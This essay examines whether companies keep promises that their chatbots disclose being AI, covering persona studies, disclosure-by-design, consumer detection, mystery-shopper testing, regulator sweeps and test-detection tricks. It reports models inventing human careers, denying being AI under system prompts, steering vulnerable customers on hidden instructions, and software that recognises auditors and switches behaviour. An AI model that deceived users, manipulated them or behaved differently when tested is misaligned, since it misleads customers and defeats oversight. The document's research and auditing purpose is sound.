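Many customers never ask whether they are talking to an AI but do ask about the adviser's background. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, studied how sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, describe their expertise. Diep tested each model with six system prompts, two neutral and four assigning a professional persona, and held 50 conversations under each prompt. In every conversation, Diep asked the same four questions about how the model acquired its knowledge, how it reasons, what its limits are and why its reasoning can be trusted, which produced 19,200 answers in total.

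The models acknowledged in some way that they were AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers under the neutral prompts, but in 36.2% under the professional personas. The average was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and only 3.8% of the neurosurgeon's answers to the first question mentioned AI. In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Model size was only weakly related to disclosure, so choosing a larger model would not reliably have helped.

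None of the four questions was "Are you an AI?", so the 36.2% is not comparable with the rates in *RealityTest*. A model that invents a medical career might still tell the truth if asked directly. The system prompts also encouraged invention. The one for the neurosurgeon specified 25 years of experience at top medical centres. Still, a patient who hears about thousands of invented operations has been misled, even if they never asked whether they were talking to an AI.

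A second experiment tested how added instructions affected disclosure by the neurosurgeon persona. With no added instruction, 22.7% of answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, and telling the model it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Diep found that this last instruction raised disclosure by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but its effect on individual models ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90.

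An honest company could add that sentence to its chatbot's system prompt with almost no effort. It would still have to test the chatbot, because a third of the answers didn't disclose that it was an AI even with the sentence in the prompt.

### What a developer requires

A developer can influence disclosure through its contracts with deployers and through how it trains its models, and Anthropic does both. Its *Usage Policy* requires every consumer-facing chatbot built on its models to tell users they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The policy also bans fake personas that mislead people about whether they are talking to a human, and its examples include fake reviews and "bots that claim to be human". It exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the current version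 took effect on 12 November 2026.

These rules overlap closely with a non-deception pledge, and they apply even to deployers that never made one. Anthropic says it monitors use of its products and may warn, restrict or cut off a customer that breaks the rules. It can notice a breach more easily than any outside party, because deployers that use Anthropic's own service have to send it their system prompts. But the penalties affect only a deployer's access to the model. The policy doesn't promise to tell the public which companies broke the rules, so a customer can't treat Anthropic's silence as proof that a shop's chatbot is honest.

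Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its AI, Claude, to behave. Most of it sets out factors for Claude to weigh, but the rule on identity is firmer. According to the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when playing a persona with another name.

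The UK researchers ran their tests after Anthropic had published that rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 still disclosed that it was an AI less than 5% of the time when its system prompt told it not to. That doesn't prove the model usually broke the rule, because a model can fail the test by being evasive, without denying that it is an AI. Anthropic may also have trained the model before it settled the rule's wording. But the rule is meant to protect people who want a clear answer, and a customer who asked directly would almost never have got one.

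### Why a developer's score cannot verify a shop's pledge

Suppose two shops rent Claude Opus 4.6. One gives it no persona, and the other names it Emma and adds a sentence telling it never to say it is AI. If their results match the researchers', the first shop's chatbot will admit to being AI about nine times in ten when customers ask, and the second's less than one time in 20. Both shops could truthfully advertise the developer's test score, so a regulator who relied on that score couldn't tell them apart.

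A low score is a useful warning that a chatbot may claim to be human without anyone intending it, so a company that chose Mistral Large or GPT-4o for customer service would have good reason to test its system prompt carefully. A high score mainly shows that the chatbot can answer honestly, and doesn't show whether the deployer has allowed it to.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the older results are a poor guide to how those models will behave, given the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. More powerful models were not always more open, since Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored well above its larger Opus 4.6. The code and written questions for *RealityTest* are public, so anyone who can pay for access to a new model can repeat the test. Collecting 60,000 answers from one model took the researchers about 50 minutes.

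A tester would learn much more about a shop by asking the same questions with the shop's own system prompt. An auditor could request a copy and find out within an hour how often Emma claims to be human, but would need separate evidence that the shop really uses that prompt. Without both the prompt and that evidence, outsiders have to question the live chatbot.

### Disclosure that a deployer cannot switch off

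Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", in which developers would build models that clearly say they are AI whenever a user directly asks, regardless of the deployer's system prompt. Developers could reward honest answers during training and train models specifically to resist instructions to lie. They could also add a filter that recognises questions about identity and corrects false replies. Unlike a label on a web page, a model that answers honestly would also help people on the phone.

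The obvious objection is that someone who pays for an interactive detective story doesn't want the detective to announce that it is a language model. The proposal allows for this by treating roles differently from identity. A model may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you the captain of the starship?" because an AI can play those parts, but it must not answer yes to "Are you human?" because no AI can truthfully say so. A user who wants the story to continue can avoid asking that question.

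This doesn't fully solve the problem. One character in a detective story might well ask another whether she is human, especially if the story is about robots. Anthropic's rule deals with this by protecting only users who sincerely want to know, but sincerity is hard to judge from text. A dishonest deployer could also exploit the exception by writing in the system prompt that every customer has agreed to a game in which Emma is a real person. Gausen and colleagues' stricter rule would occasionally interrupt a story. That seems worth it to protect people from scams, and a shop's customers would lose nothing, because someone asking about a refund hasn't asked for fiction.

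Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. Gausen and colleagues write that deployers cannot, on their own, remove disclosure that is part of the model's behaviour. That is too strong for a model whose files the deployer holds, because the deployer can train the behaviour out of it or keep using an older model that never had it. Even when a model runs only on the developer's computers, the deployer's software usually carries the messages between the model and the customer, and a few lines of code could replace "I'm an AI" with "I'm Emma from the support team".

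Built-in disclosure would still make deception harder. A deployer can now suppress honest answers by typing one sentence, which costs nothing and needs no technical skill. Retraining a model or rewriting its replies takes more work and usually involves more people who might reveal it. It would also leave better evidence of intent, because a shop can claim it never expected a friendly persona to mislead anyone but would struggle to innocently explain software that deletes the words "I'm an AI".

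The protection would reach only people who ask. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that public campaigns could teach more people to do so. They considered but rejected a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always make a model identify itself. People would have to know the phrase, small variations might not work, and a deceiver would know which words to train the model to ignore. Ordinary questions avoid those problems, but if only a third of customers ask directly, even an honest model would leave the other two-thirds to work out for themselves whether they are talking to an AI.

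If nearly every chatbot admitted to being AI, the remaining lies could also become more effective, because customers would reasonably start to believe a chatbot that said it was human. The companies most willing to alter their models would then benefit from other companies' honesty.

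## What customers notice and how they react

Fewer than a third of people directly ask a suspected chatbot whether it is human, and they can't ask a picture or a review whether AI made it. So customers who wonder whether a company is keeping its promise mostly have to rely on what they notice.

### Recognising AI-written reviews

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked 288 UK adults to sort 50 product reviews into real and fake. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rest, with instructions to vary their length, use slang and make occasional spelling mistakes. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who felt more confident or knew AI models well were no more accurate.

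Participants called 35.8% of the AI-written reviews and 34.2% of the real ones fake, so a shopper's suspicion is almost no evidence that a review is fake. Meng and colleagues cite a UK government study that found at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. If exactly one in ten were fake, and these were as hard to recognise as those in the experiment, a review that a shopper called fake would have a 10.4% chance of being fake.

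Other experiments with reviews had similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-made content. In one, 151 online consumers judged restaurant reviews correctly 53.2% of the time, and in another 80 people got about half right. Of 24 estimates for text of all kinds, only two were clearly above chance. Some of the studies had fewer than ten judges, too few to prove much, but most of the larger ones also found people did little better than guessing.

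People may be better at spotting AI when they are looking for it. In a small experiment with 21 women that Ramos includes, participants who knew their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. A pledge could have the opposite effect from a warning, by giving customers a reason to stop looking.

Practice with AI also seems to help with longer texts. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect that AI wrote the book they are reviewing, people who write with language models every day recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Reviews give even these readers little text to judge, since the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues analysed averaged 30 words.

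### Recognising AI-made pictures

People do better with pictures, but their scores depend heavily on which pictures they see. Pavão (2025) chose difficult ones for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 165 people scored 54%. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), more than 12,500 people who took a Microsoft quiz scored 62%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of AI images, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. A brand can discard the pictures that look artificial, so its customers would mostly see the difficult ones.

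The most encouraging result is the 85.2% average accuracy that Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. They tested 1,664 people on real portraits and on AI versions made in July 2025. People using computers did slightly better than people using phones, but age mattered much more. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues put accuracy at 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. They think the overall score was high partly because the task was simple. Participants saw one portrait at a time, half of the portraits were real, and everyone had practised on four examples with the answers provided.

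Even 85% accuracy is too low for checking a company's pledge. Suppose one in every 100 of a brand's pictures shows an AI-made person. A viewer as accurate as the average participant would probably flag it, but would also flag about 14 of the 99 real photographs, so only one in 18 flagged pictures would be synthetic. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Aerie built a brand based on 'real.'*, expects "eagle-eyed consumers" to be quick to spot anything that looks like AI in Aerie's advertising. They may well be, but most of the pictures they reported would show real women.

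Customers could instead ask an AI model whether the picture is AI-generated. The best of the 19 models that Kim and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8% on the same portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly labeled every AI portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI, so a brand could fairly dispute its result.

Groups may also be better than individuals at spotting AI-generated pictures. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) points out that most experiments test people alone on a fixed set of pictures, whereas members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI examine pictures together. Customers can help check a company's pledge even if not all of them are good judges, as long as someone who is can show the others what is wrong with a picture.

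### Why memories of a notice are weak evidence

A customer may be more confident about whether a chat window carried an AI notice, but people misremember this too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, but the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

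- The first group saw no disclosure.
- The second saw a card saying that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, which stayed up for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat.
- The third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that aim. The card also quoted those instructions.

Afterwards, 29.5% of the group with no disclosure said they had seen an AI label. Since 98% of that group knew they had been talking to an AI, some may have assumed they learned this from a label. So even if three in ten of a shop's customers told a regulator they remembered a notice, the shop might never have shown one.

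If customers don't remember a notice, that doesn't prove there wasn't one, either. In the second group 97.8% correctly remembered the label, but they had to look at it for ten seconds, which few shops require. A customer could easily miss a line of small grey type. A dated screenshot would be far better evidence than a customer's memory of seeing a notice or not seeing one.

### Knowing it is AI, but not what it is for

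The label made no difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose 12.6 points with no disclosure and 13.1 points with the label. When the card also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions, support rose only 6.3 points. Participants who saw that card also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The experiment can't show which part of the extra information mattered, because they saw all of it together.

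A shop could keep a promise not to pass off its chatbot as a person and still steer customers without their knowledge. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such steering on 2,012 people who were choosing an e-book to keep. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. When an ordinary search page placed those books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot had instructions to push them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of that group noticed any steering.

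With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the figure fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to conflict with the result from the policy experiment, perhaps because Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some products but didn't show them its instructions. Shoppers may also mind a sponsored novel less than a hidden political campaign. On this evidence, telling customers about a commercial motive does not reliably protect them.

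### What disclosure costs a seller

Telling people that a chatbot is AI had no effect in the policy experiment because they already knew, but it can have a large effect on customers who think they are talking to a person.

The best-known evidence is a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), reported in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) reports that they were customers of a financial services company, and that the chatbots disclosed they were chatbots at the start, after the conversation, after a purchase or not at all. Chatbots that did not disclose this sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

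Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing the chatbot later reduced the loss of sales, but later disclosure would come too late to satisfy the EU's AI Act, and customers who find out after buying can't use the information to decide whether to buy.

The calls were highly structured and took place before today's chatbots existed, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to current losses. A later experiment found a much smaller effect, although it measured something different. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied calls from a Chinese freight platform to 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The calls were about possible work, so the drivers may have had more reason to stay on the line than they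 would for a sales pitch. In the same experiment, interjections and filler words improved the results even when the chatbot had disclosed that it was a chatbot. A company can therefore obey a disclosure law and still benefit from making its chatbot sound human.

Evidence on labelled advertisements is mixed. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes research from New York University and Emory University in which an "AI-generated" label reduced the share of people who clicked by about 31.5%. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* reports that MediaScience, a research company, tested four kinds of label on video advertisements with 900 Americans and found no significant harm to brand choice, memory or liking.

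According to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video platform. It therefore had a commercial interest in the result, although a university institute also took part. The study could also have missed a real fall in the share of people choosing the advertised brand. If its five groups were equal, each had 180 people. If half of the unlabelled group chose the brand, a fall of up to about ten percentage points in a labelled group could have been attributed to chance.

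Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested how people's trust changes when others admit to using AI in their work. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had checked the work, and it fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. The experiments measured trust, not sales, and the effect may fade as AI becomes more common, according to an article from the University of Arizona.

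### What Aerie's and iHeart's figures measure

If admitting to using AI makes customers trust a company less, promising to avoid it might win customers. Aerie and iHeart have both made such pledges and both have impressive figures, but neither figure shows what effect the pledge had.

Hinchliffe reports that Aerie has grown from a $225 million brand in 2010 to a $2 billion one now, and she calls its 2014 promise not to retouch models key to that growth. Aerie's promise about AI dates only from October 2025, so it can't have caused most of the increase. Even the effect of the 2014 promise is hard to separate from that of other changes, such as those in products, prices, shops and competitors.

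iHeart's figure comes from its own consumer research. According to Radio Ink, 90% of consumers said they wanted their media from a real human, although 70% already used AI in some form. The company did the survey before it made its pledge, so the survey measured what people said they wanted and not whether they listened more afterwards.

People's stated opinions of AI can be a poor guide to what they enjoy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and could name a favourite. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made. Whatever their opinion of AI art, at least a third of people chose as their favourite an AI-made picture that they believed was human work.

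Both companies could have properly tested how their pledges affect customers. Aerie could show its slogan to a random half of its website's visitors and compare what the two halves buy. iHeart could have introduced "Guaranteed Human" in some cities before others and compared audiences. But these tests would only measure what a company gains by making the promise, and it could gain that even if it broke the promise.

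### When it pays to hide AI, and when it pays to deny using it

Companies have a clear motive to hide AI, based on the advertising research. In a field test on Google's advertising network, wholly AI-made advertisements drew 19% more clicks than human-made ones, according to The Decoder. If that gain and the 31.5% loss from labelling both applied to one campaign, an AI-made replacement for a human-made advertisement that drew 1,000 clicks would draw 1,190 without a label and about 815 with one. An honest company would then do better to keep the human-made version, because switching to AI would bring more clicks only if the company left off the label.

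The risk of exposure weakens that motive, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a firm loses 18% of its customers' trust if it admits to using AI, as in the experiment with investors, and 30%, an invented figure, if someone else exposes it. Hiding AI then loses the firm less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. Customers who struggle to recognise AI are unlikely to expose it that often by themselves.

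Labels on other companies' content could make hiding AI even more attractive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study with 1,354 participants, found that labels on AI images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures. If people take a missing label as a sign of honesty, they could also become more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled AI pictures.

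MediaPost reports that the IAB, an advertising trade body, cites the 31.5% loss in a framework to support disclosing AI use only where it could mislead consumers. A label on an AI-drawn bathroom wall would protect few people. But if advertisers decide for themselves which uses could mislead, they have an incentive to leave labels off, because labels would lose them clicks.

Where customers will pay for work made without AI, a company has the opposite motive, to claim that it uses none. Chen and colleagues found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite, even when AI had made it. So a shopper who loves an advertisement may be more likely to believe that the woman in it is real. A brand that secretly used AI-generated models could attract the same shoppers as Aerie without paying for a photo shoot.

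## Testing live services from outside

A customer who suspects a chatbot usually has only one conversation to go on, but a tester posing as a customer can hold hundreds, ask in each whether the other party is human, and count the answers. Laboratory researchers run similar tests with system prompts they wrote themselves. Tests of a live service use whatever prompt the company is running that day, so the results bear directly on the company's pledge but are harder to interpret.

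### Posing as a customer

Suppose a furniture shop promises "no hidden bots", meaning that customers will always know when they are talking to AI. A fair test would go roughly like this:

1. List every channel the shop uses to talk to customers, such as web chat, its app, WhatsApp, email and the phone. Calls that the shop makes itself are easy to forget, because a tester can't start one. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who got a sales call from "Daniel" and took several minutes to realise that Daniel was AI.
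2. Decide what counts as a breach. A missing notice and a false answer are different failures and need separate counts. Some answers are open to argument. By Gausen and colleagues' distinction between roles and identity, a chatbot may answer yes to "Are you a woman?" Many shoppers would take that as a claim to be a person, so a tester should grade it separately from a yes to "Are you a human?"
3. Fix the questions and the number of conversations in advance. Otherwise a tester could stop as soon as the results looked suitably good or bad. The wording of the question strongly affected the answers in the laboratory, so the questions should come from members of the public.
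4. Spread the conversations at random over days and nights, languages, and new and old accounts. Ask early in some conversations and late in others. A shop may have people answering at noon and AI at midnight.
5. Record the whole screen from before the first message, with the date and the account. A cropped screenshot of a false answer doesn't show whether a banner above it said "AI assistant".
6. Have two people grade the transcripts without knowing which shop they came from. They should sort the answers into admissions, claims to be human and evasive replies.
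7. Repeat the test at intervals the shop can't predict, because its system prompt may change.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a person or an AI produced the replies. In 2019 the *New York Times* tested Duplex, a Google service that phoned restaurants to book tables. According to *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, people had made three of the four successful bookings. The man who answered one call thought the caller sounded "perfectly human", and Google later confirmed that the caller was a person. Google also said that about a quarter of Duplex calls started with a human, and that a human stepped in during about 15% of the rest.

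Testers can also mistake a person for an AI. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Texas call-centre worker whose callers take her for AI three or four times a month. She tells them, "I am a real person." A tester who hears that answer has found a serious breach if the speaker is an AI, but the answer may be true.

A tester can open 20 chats at once. If "Emma" sends a long, relevant reply in all 20 within two seconds, one person can't be typing them. Several employees might share the name, but a regulator could demand the shop's staffing records, which would show how many were on duty.

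### How many conversations are enough

Tests that find no breach only set an upper limit on how often breaches happen. The formula for sampling a brand's pictures also works for conversations. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of them, the chance that *n* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually find the *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

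| Conversations, none with a failure | Ceiling on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | About 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | About 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | Below 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Practically zero | 5% |

If 300 tests turn up no failures, they support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, while 100 tests would miss a 1% failure rate more than a third of the time. A rate under 1% can still affect many people. A shop that left out its AI notice in 0.9% of a million conversations a year would omit it 9,000 times, and it would have about a 7% chance of passing all 300 tests.

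The calculation works only if the tests resemble a random sample of the conversations that the claim covers. Suppose nine in ten of the shop's customers use web chat and the rest call. When asked, the web chatbot always admits to being AI, but the phone chatbot claims to be human 20% of the time. If customers on both channels ask equally often, 2% of those who ask get a false answer. A tester who holds 300 web chats will find nothing and wrongly report a rate below 1%. If 30 of the 300 tests were phone calls, the chance of missing the problem would be about one in 800.

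The tests also have to be independent. If a tester asks ten questions 30 times each and the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, the 300 transcripts contain only as much information as ten. With ten clean tests, the ceiling is about 26%.

A company can sample its real conversations, which an outside tester can't. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a company-affiliated author's field study of an AI sales agent, human auditors reviewed random samples of real chats from each website and month. They read 2,000 conversations with the new agent, 2,000 with another AI and 1,000 with human salespeople, without knowing which group each came from. Among other things, they checked whether the agent disclosed that it was AI when asked. They also read every conversation that a visitor complained about or an automated monitor flagged.

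The company's sample of real conversations shows what customers say, but few of them may ask whether the agent is human. If one customer in 50 asks, 2,000 conversations include only about 40 such questions, and 40 honest answers put the upper limit on the rate of lying at about 7%. A tester who asks every time can check this answer more precisely, since 300 honest answers lower the limit to 1%. The company's sample is still better for finding missing notices and unexpected lies.

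### What regulators' sweeps have found

The largest outside checks of online businesses in Europe are "sweeps", in which national authorities examine many websites for breaches of consumer law at the same time. The European Commission's *Sweeps* gives the results by year of check. The results on reviews came out in January 2022, and those on influencers in February 2024.

| Year of check | Subject | Sample | Main result |
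|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Online reviews | 223 major websites | 55% potentially broke the law |
| 2022 | Manipulative design | 399 online shops | 148 (37%) used at least one of three tricks |
| 2022 | Black Friday discounts | 16,000 products on 176 websites | At least 43% of the websites broke the rules |
| 2023 | Influencers' advertising | 576 influencers | 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically said so |
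| 2024 | Second-hand goods | 356 traders | Authorities marked 185 for further investigation |
| 2025 | Prices and discounts | 314 traders | At least 30% broke the rules on price reductions |

The review sweep mostly checked what websites said about their reviews. Of the 223 websites, 118 did not explain how they prevented fake reviews, and 104 did not explain how they collected and processed reviews. For 144 websites, the authorities couldn't confirm that the trader was doing enough to make sure reviewers had used the product. None of these figures shows how many reviews were fake. The European Commission's *Protecting consumers from misleading reviews* (2022) nevertheless states in its title that 55% of the websites "violate EU law", without the word "potentially".

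The influencer sweep is closer to a test of a disclosure promise, because the authorities looked at the posts themselves. They found that 38% of the influencers did not use the labels that platforms provide for paid content. Some used vaguer words, such as "collaboration", and others just thanked the brand. The authorities marked 62% for further investigation. An influencer's contract with a brand would still be stronger evidence, since an outsider can't always tell from a post whether the influencer was paid.

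The 2022 Black Friday sweep is probably the best model for testing chatbots, because the authorities used software to follow the same products for weeks. One shop charged €27.99 for a product, raised the price to €39.99 in early November, and cut it to €23.99 on Black Friday. It advertised 40% off, when the legally correct discount was 14%. A shopper who visited once would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that says it is an AI on the day of an inspection could behave differently a week later.

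### What outsiders have tested on customer service bots

The Commission's list of sweeps, which goes back to 2007, includes none on chatbots. No regulator, consumer group or news outlet appears to have published a large field test of whether live customer service bots admit to being AI. In March 2026 Gausen and colleagues also noted a lack of evidence on whether deployed systems meet a clear standard of disclosure. One difficulty they describe is that labels appear in each company's own interface, so an auditor has no central place to check them.

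The German magazine *CHIP* has run a small test of four mobile-phone companies' bots. *Der beste Chatbot 2025* ("The best chatbot 2025"; Knitter, 2025) reported that in the first round all four, including one with the human name Tom, began every conversation by telling the customer they were talking to a bot. All four also offered ways to contact a person when asked. Only the winner, Telekom, used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, so the test provides little evidence about how newer chatbots behave. Telekom hosts copies of the reports on both rounds on its website.

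A year later, *Der beste Chatbot 2026* (Jacobi, 2026) tested the same four bots. This time O2's bot failed completely at passing customers to a person. *CHIP* may have asked in a different way, but a reader who relied on the 2025 result would have been wrong about the service in 2026. The 2026 article grades support, functions and the quality of answers, but doesn't mention whether the bots identified themselves.

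The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in *AP and ACM* (2025) that companies must make clear when a customer is dealing with a chatbot, and that it and the consumer regulator, ACM, would pay extra attention to this. ACM (2026) then asked for public comments on joint guidelines for customer service chatbots, which the two agencies expected to finish in autumn 2026. In the UK, Ofcom's *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026) lists transparency among the problems AI is likely to pose for telecoms regulation in the near future.

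### Checking a promise by reading

An outsider can also check a promise by reading what the company publishes about it. The best-known promises are the eight commitments that 16 AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, covering areas such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-made content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

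The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting the files that contain a model's weights (its learned parameters), and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but a company may have kept the promise without publishing anything. It may have good reason not to publish, since describing its security in detail could help a thief. High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made pictures and sound, partly because half of them built no models that make either and got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

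Someone who scored Aerie's pledge this way might look for public camera files from its photo shoots, find none and give it a zero. That would be a fair criticism of how Aerie supports its promise, but it would not be evidence that any of its models were synthetic. To show that Aerie had broken the promise, the critic would need a particular picture and evidence that AI had made the person in it. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment about six months after making it. If every company had to do so, a missing report would be more informative than silence is now.

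### Tracing a bad answer to the company

A recorded conversation can show what a chatbot did but often not why. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied this problem with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher from an airline. They recorded which option each model recommended without instructions, then used the system prompt to tell the model to get the customer to take the other option. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the instruction, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to push that option. One told a customer who was short of money that, "considering how tight things are", the smaller voucher was the better choice.

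The researchers then trained software to judge the replies as an outside auditor would, without seeing the system prompt. It recognised replies that exploited a customer's situation with 79% accuracy. It was much worse at detecting whether the company had told the model to push an option, because models sometimes do this without instructions. When the system prompt told the model to hide its goal and sound neutral, the software scored 53% at telling instructed from uninstructed pushing, where guessing would score 50%. Training it on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%, so auditors may be able to partly solve the problem if they can anticipate how companies word their prompts.

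Testers could also borrow the paired messages that Jiang and colleagues used, which differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". A tester who sent both kinds to a shop could see whether it treated poorer customers worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in such tactics from 10% of replies to 20%, the tester would need about 200 conversations of each kind. The result wouldn't show whether the shop had asked for this. The researchers could compare each model with and without the hidden goal, but a tester can do that only by finding out which model the shop uses and renting it.

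### When a company recognises the tester

A company can pass a test it would otherwise fail by having its software detect the test and behave differently. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the cars' software recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

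Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test more often would not have exposed the software.

A shop could write similar software for its chatbot far more cheaply. The software could look for a university's or regulator's internet address, a new account with no orders, or a question copied from a published test. It could then switch the chatbot to a system prompt that tells it to be honest, or pass the conversation to an employee. A tester who copies questions word for word from *RealityTest* therefore risks being detected.

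The remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use, as the researchers did on the road. Real customers with long order histories can ask the question in their own words during a genuine complaint. Testers can keep their wording private until they publish. They can also run an obvious test alongside a disguised one and compare the results. Suppose the chatbot never claims to be human in 200 conversations from a university's computers but does so in eight of 200 from ordinary customers' accounts. If it treated both groups alike, all eight claims would come from the customers' accounts in fewer than one in 200 such experiments. This would be strong evidence that the chatbot treated the groups differently, though an innocent difference between them, such as the customers' longer conversations, could be the cause.

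An employee or an auditor with inside access could expose such a switch, and the switch would be strong evidence of intent. The same is true of software that deletes a chatbot's honest answers.

### Legal risks for testers

Testing under a false name can break a website's terms of service, which often ban fake accounts and automated messages. American researchers long worried that this might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that academics who planned to use fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a crime under it merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly the next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. But a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the tester's account. In 2021, Facebook closed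 the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising.

Recording phone tests may also break the law. Federal law and most states let people record calls they take part in, but California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. That makes it harder to collect evidence about phone chatbots under AB 1609. Asking for consent might reveal the test. It is unclear whether the law requires an AI system's consent, and the tester doesn't know in advance whether a person will answer. Text chats avoid most of this difficulty because the company sends the tester every reply in writing.

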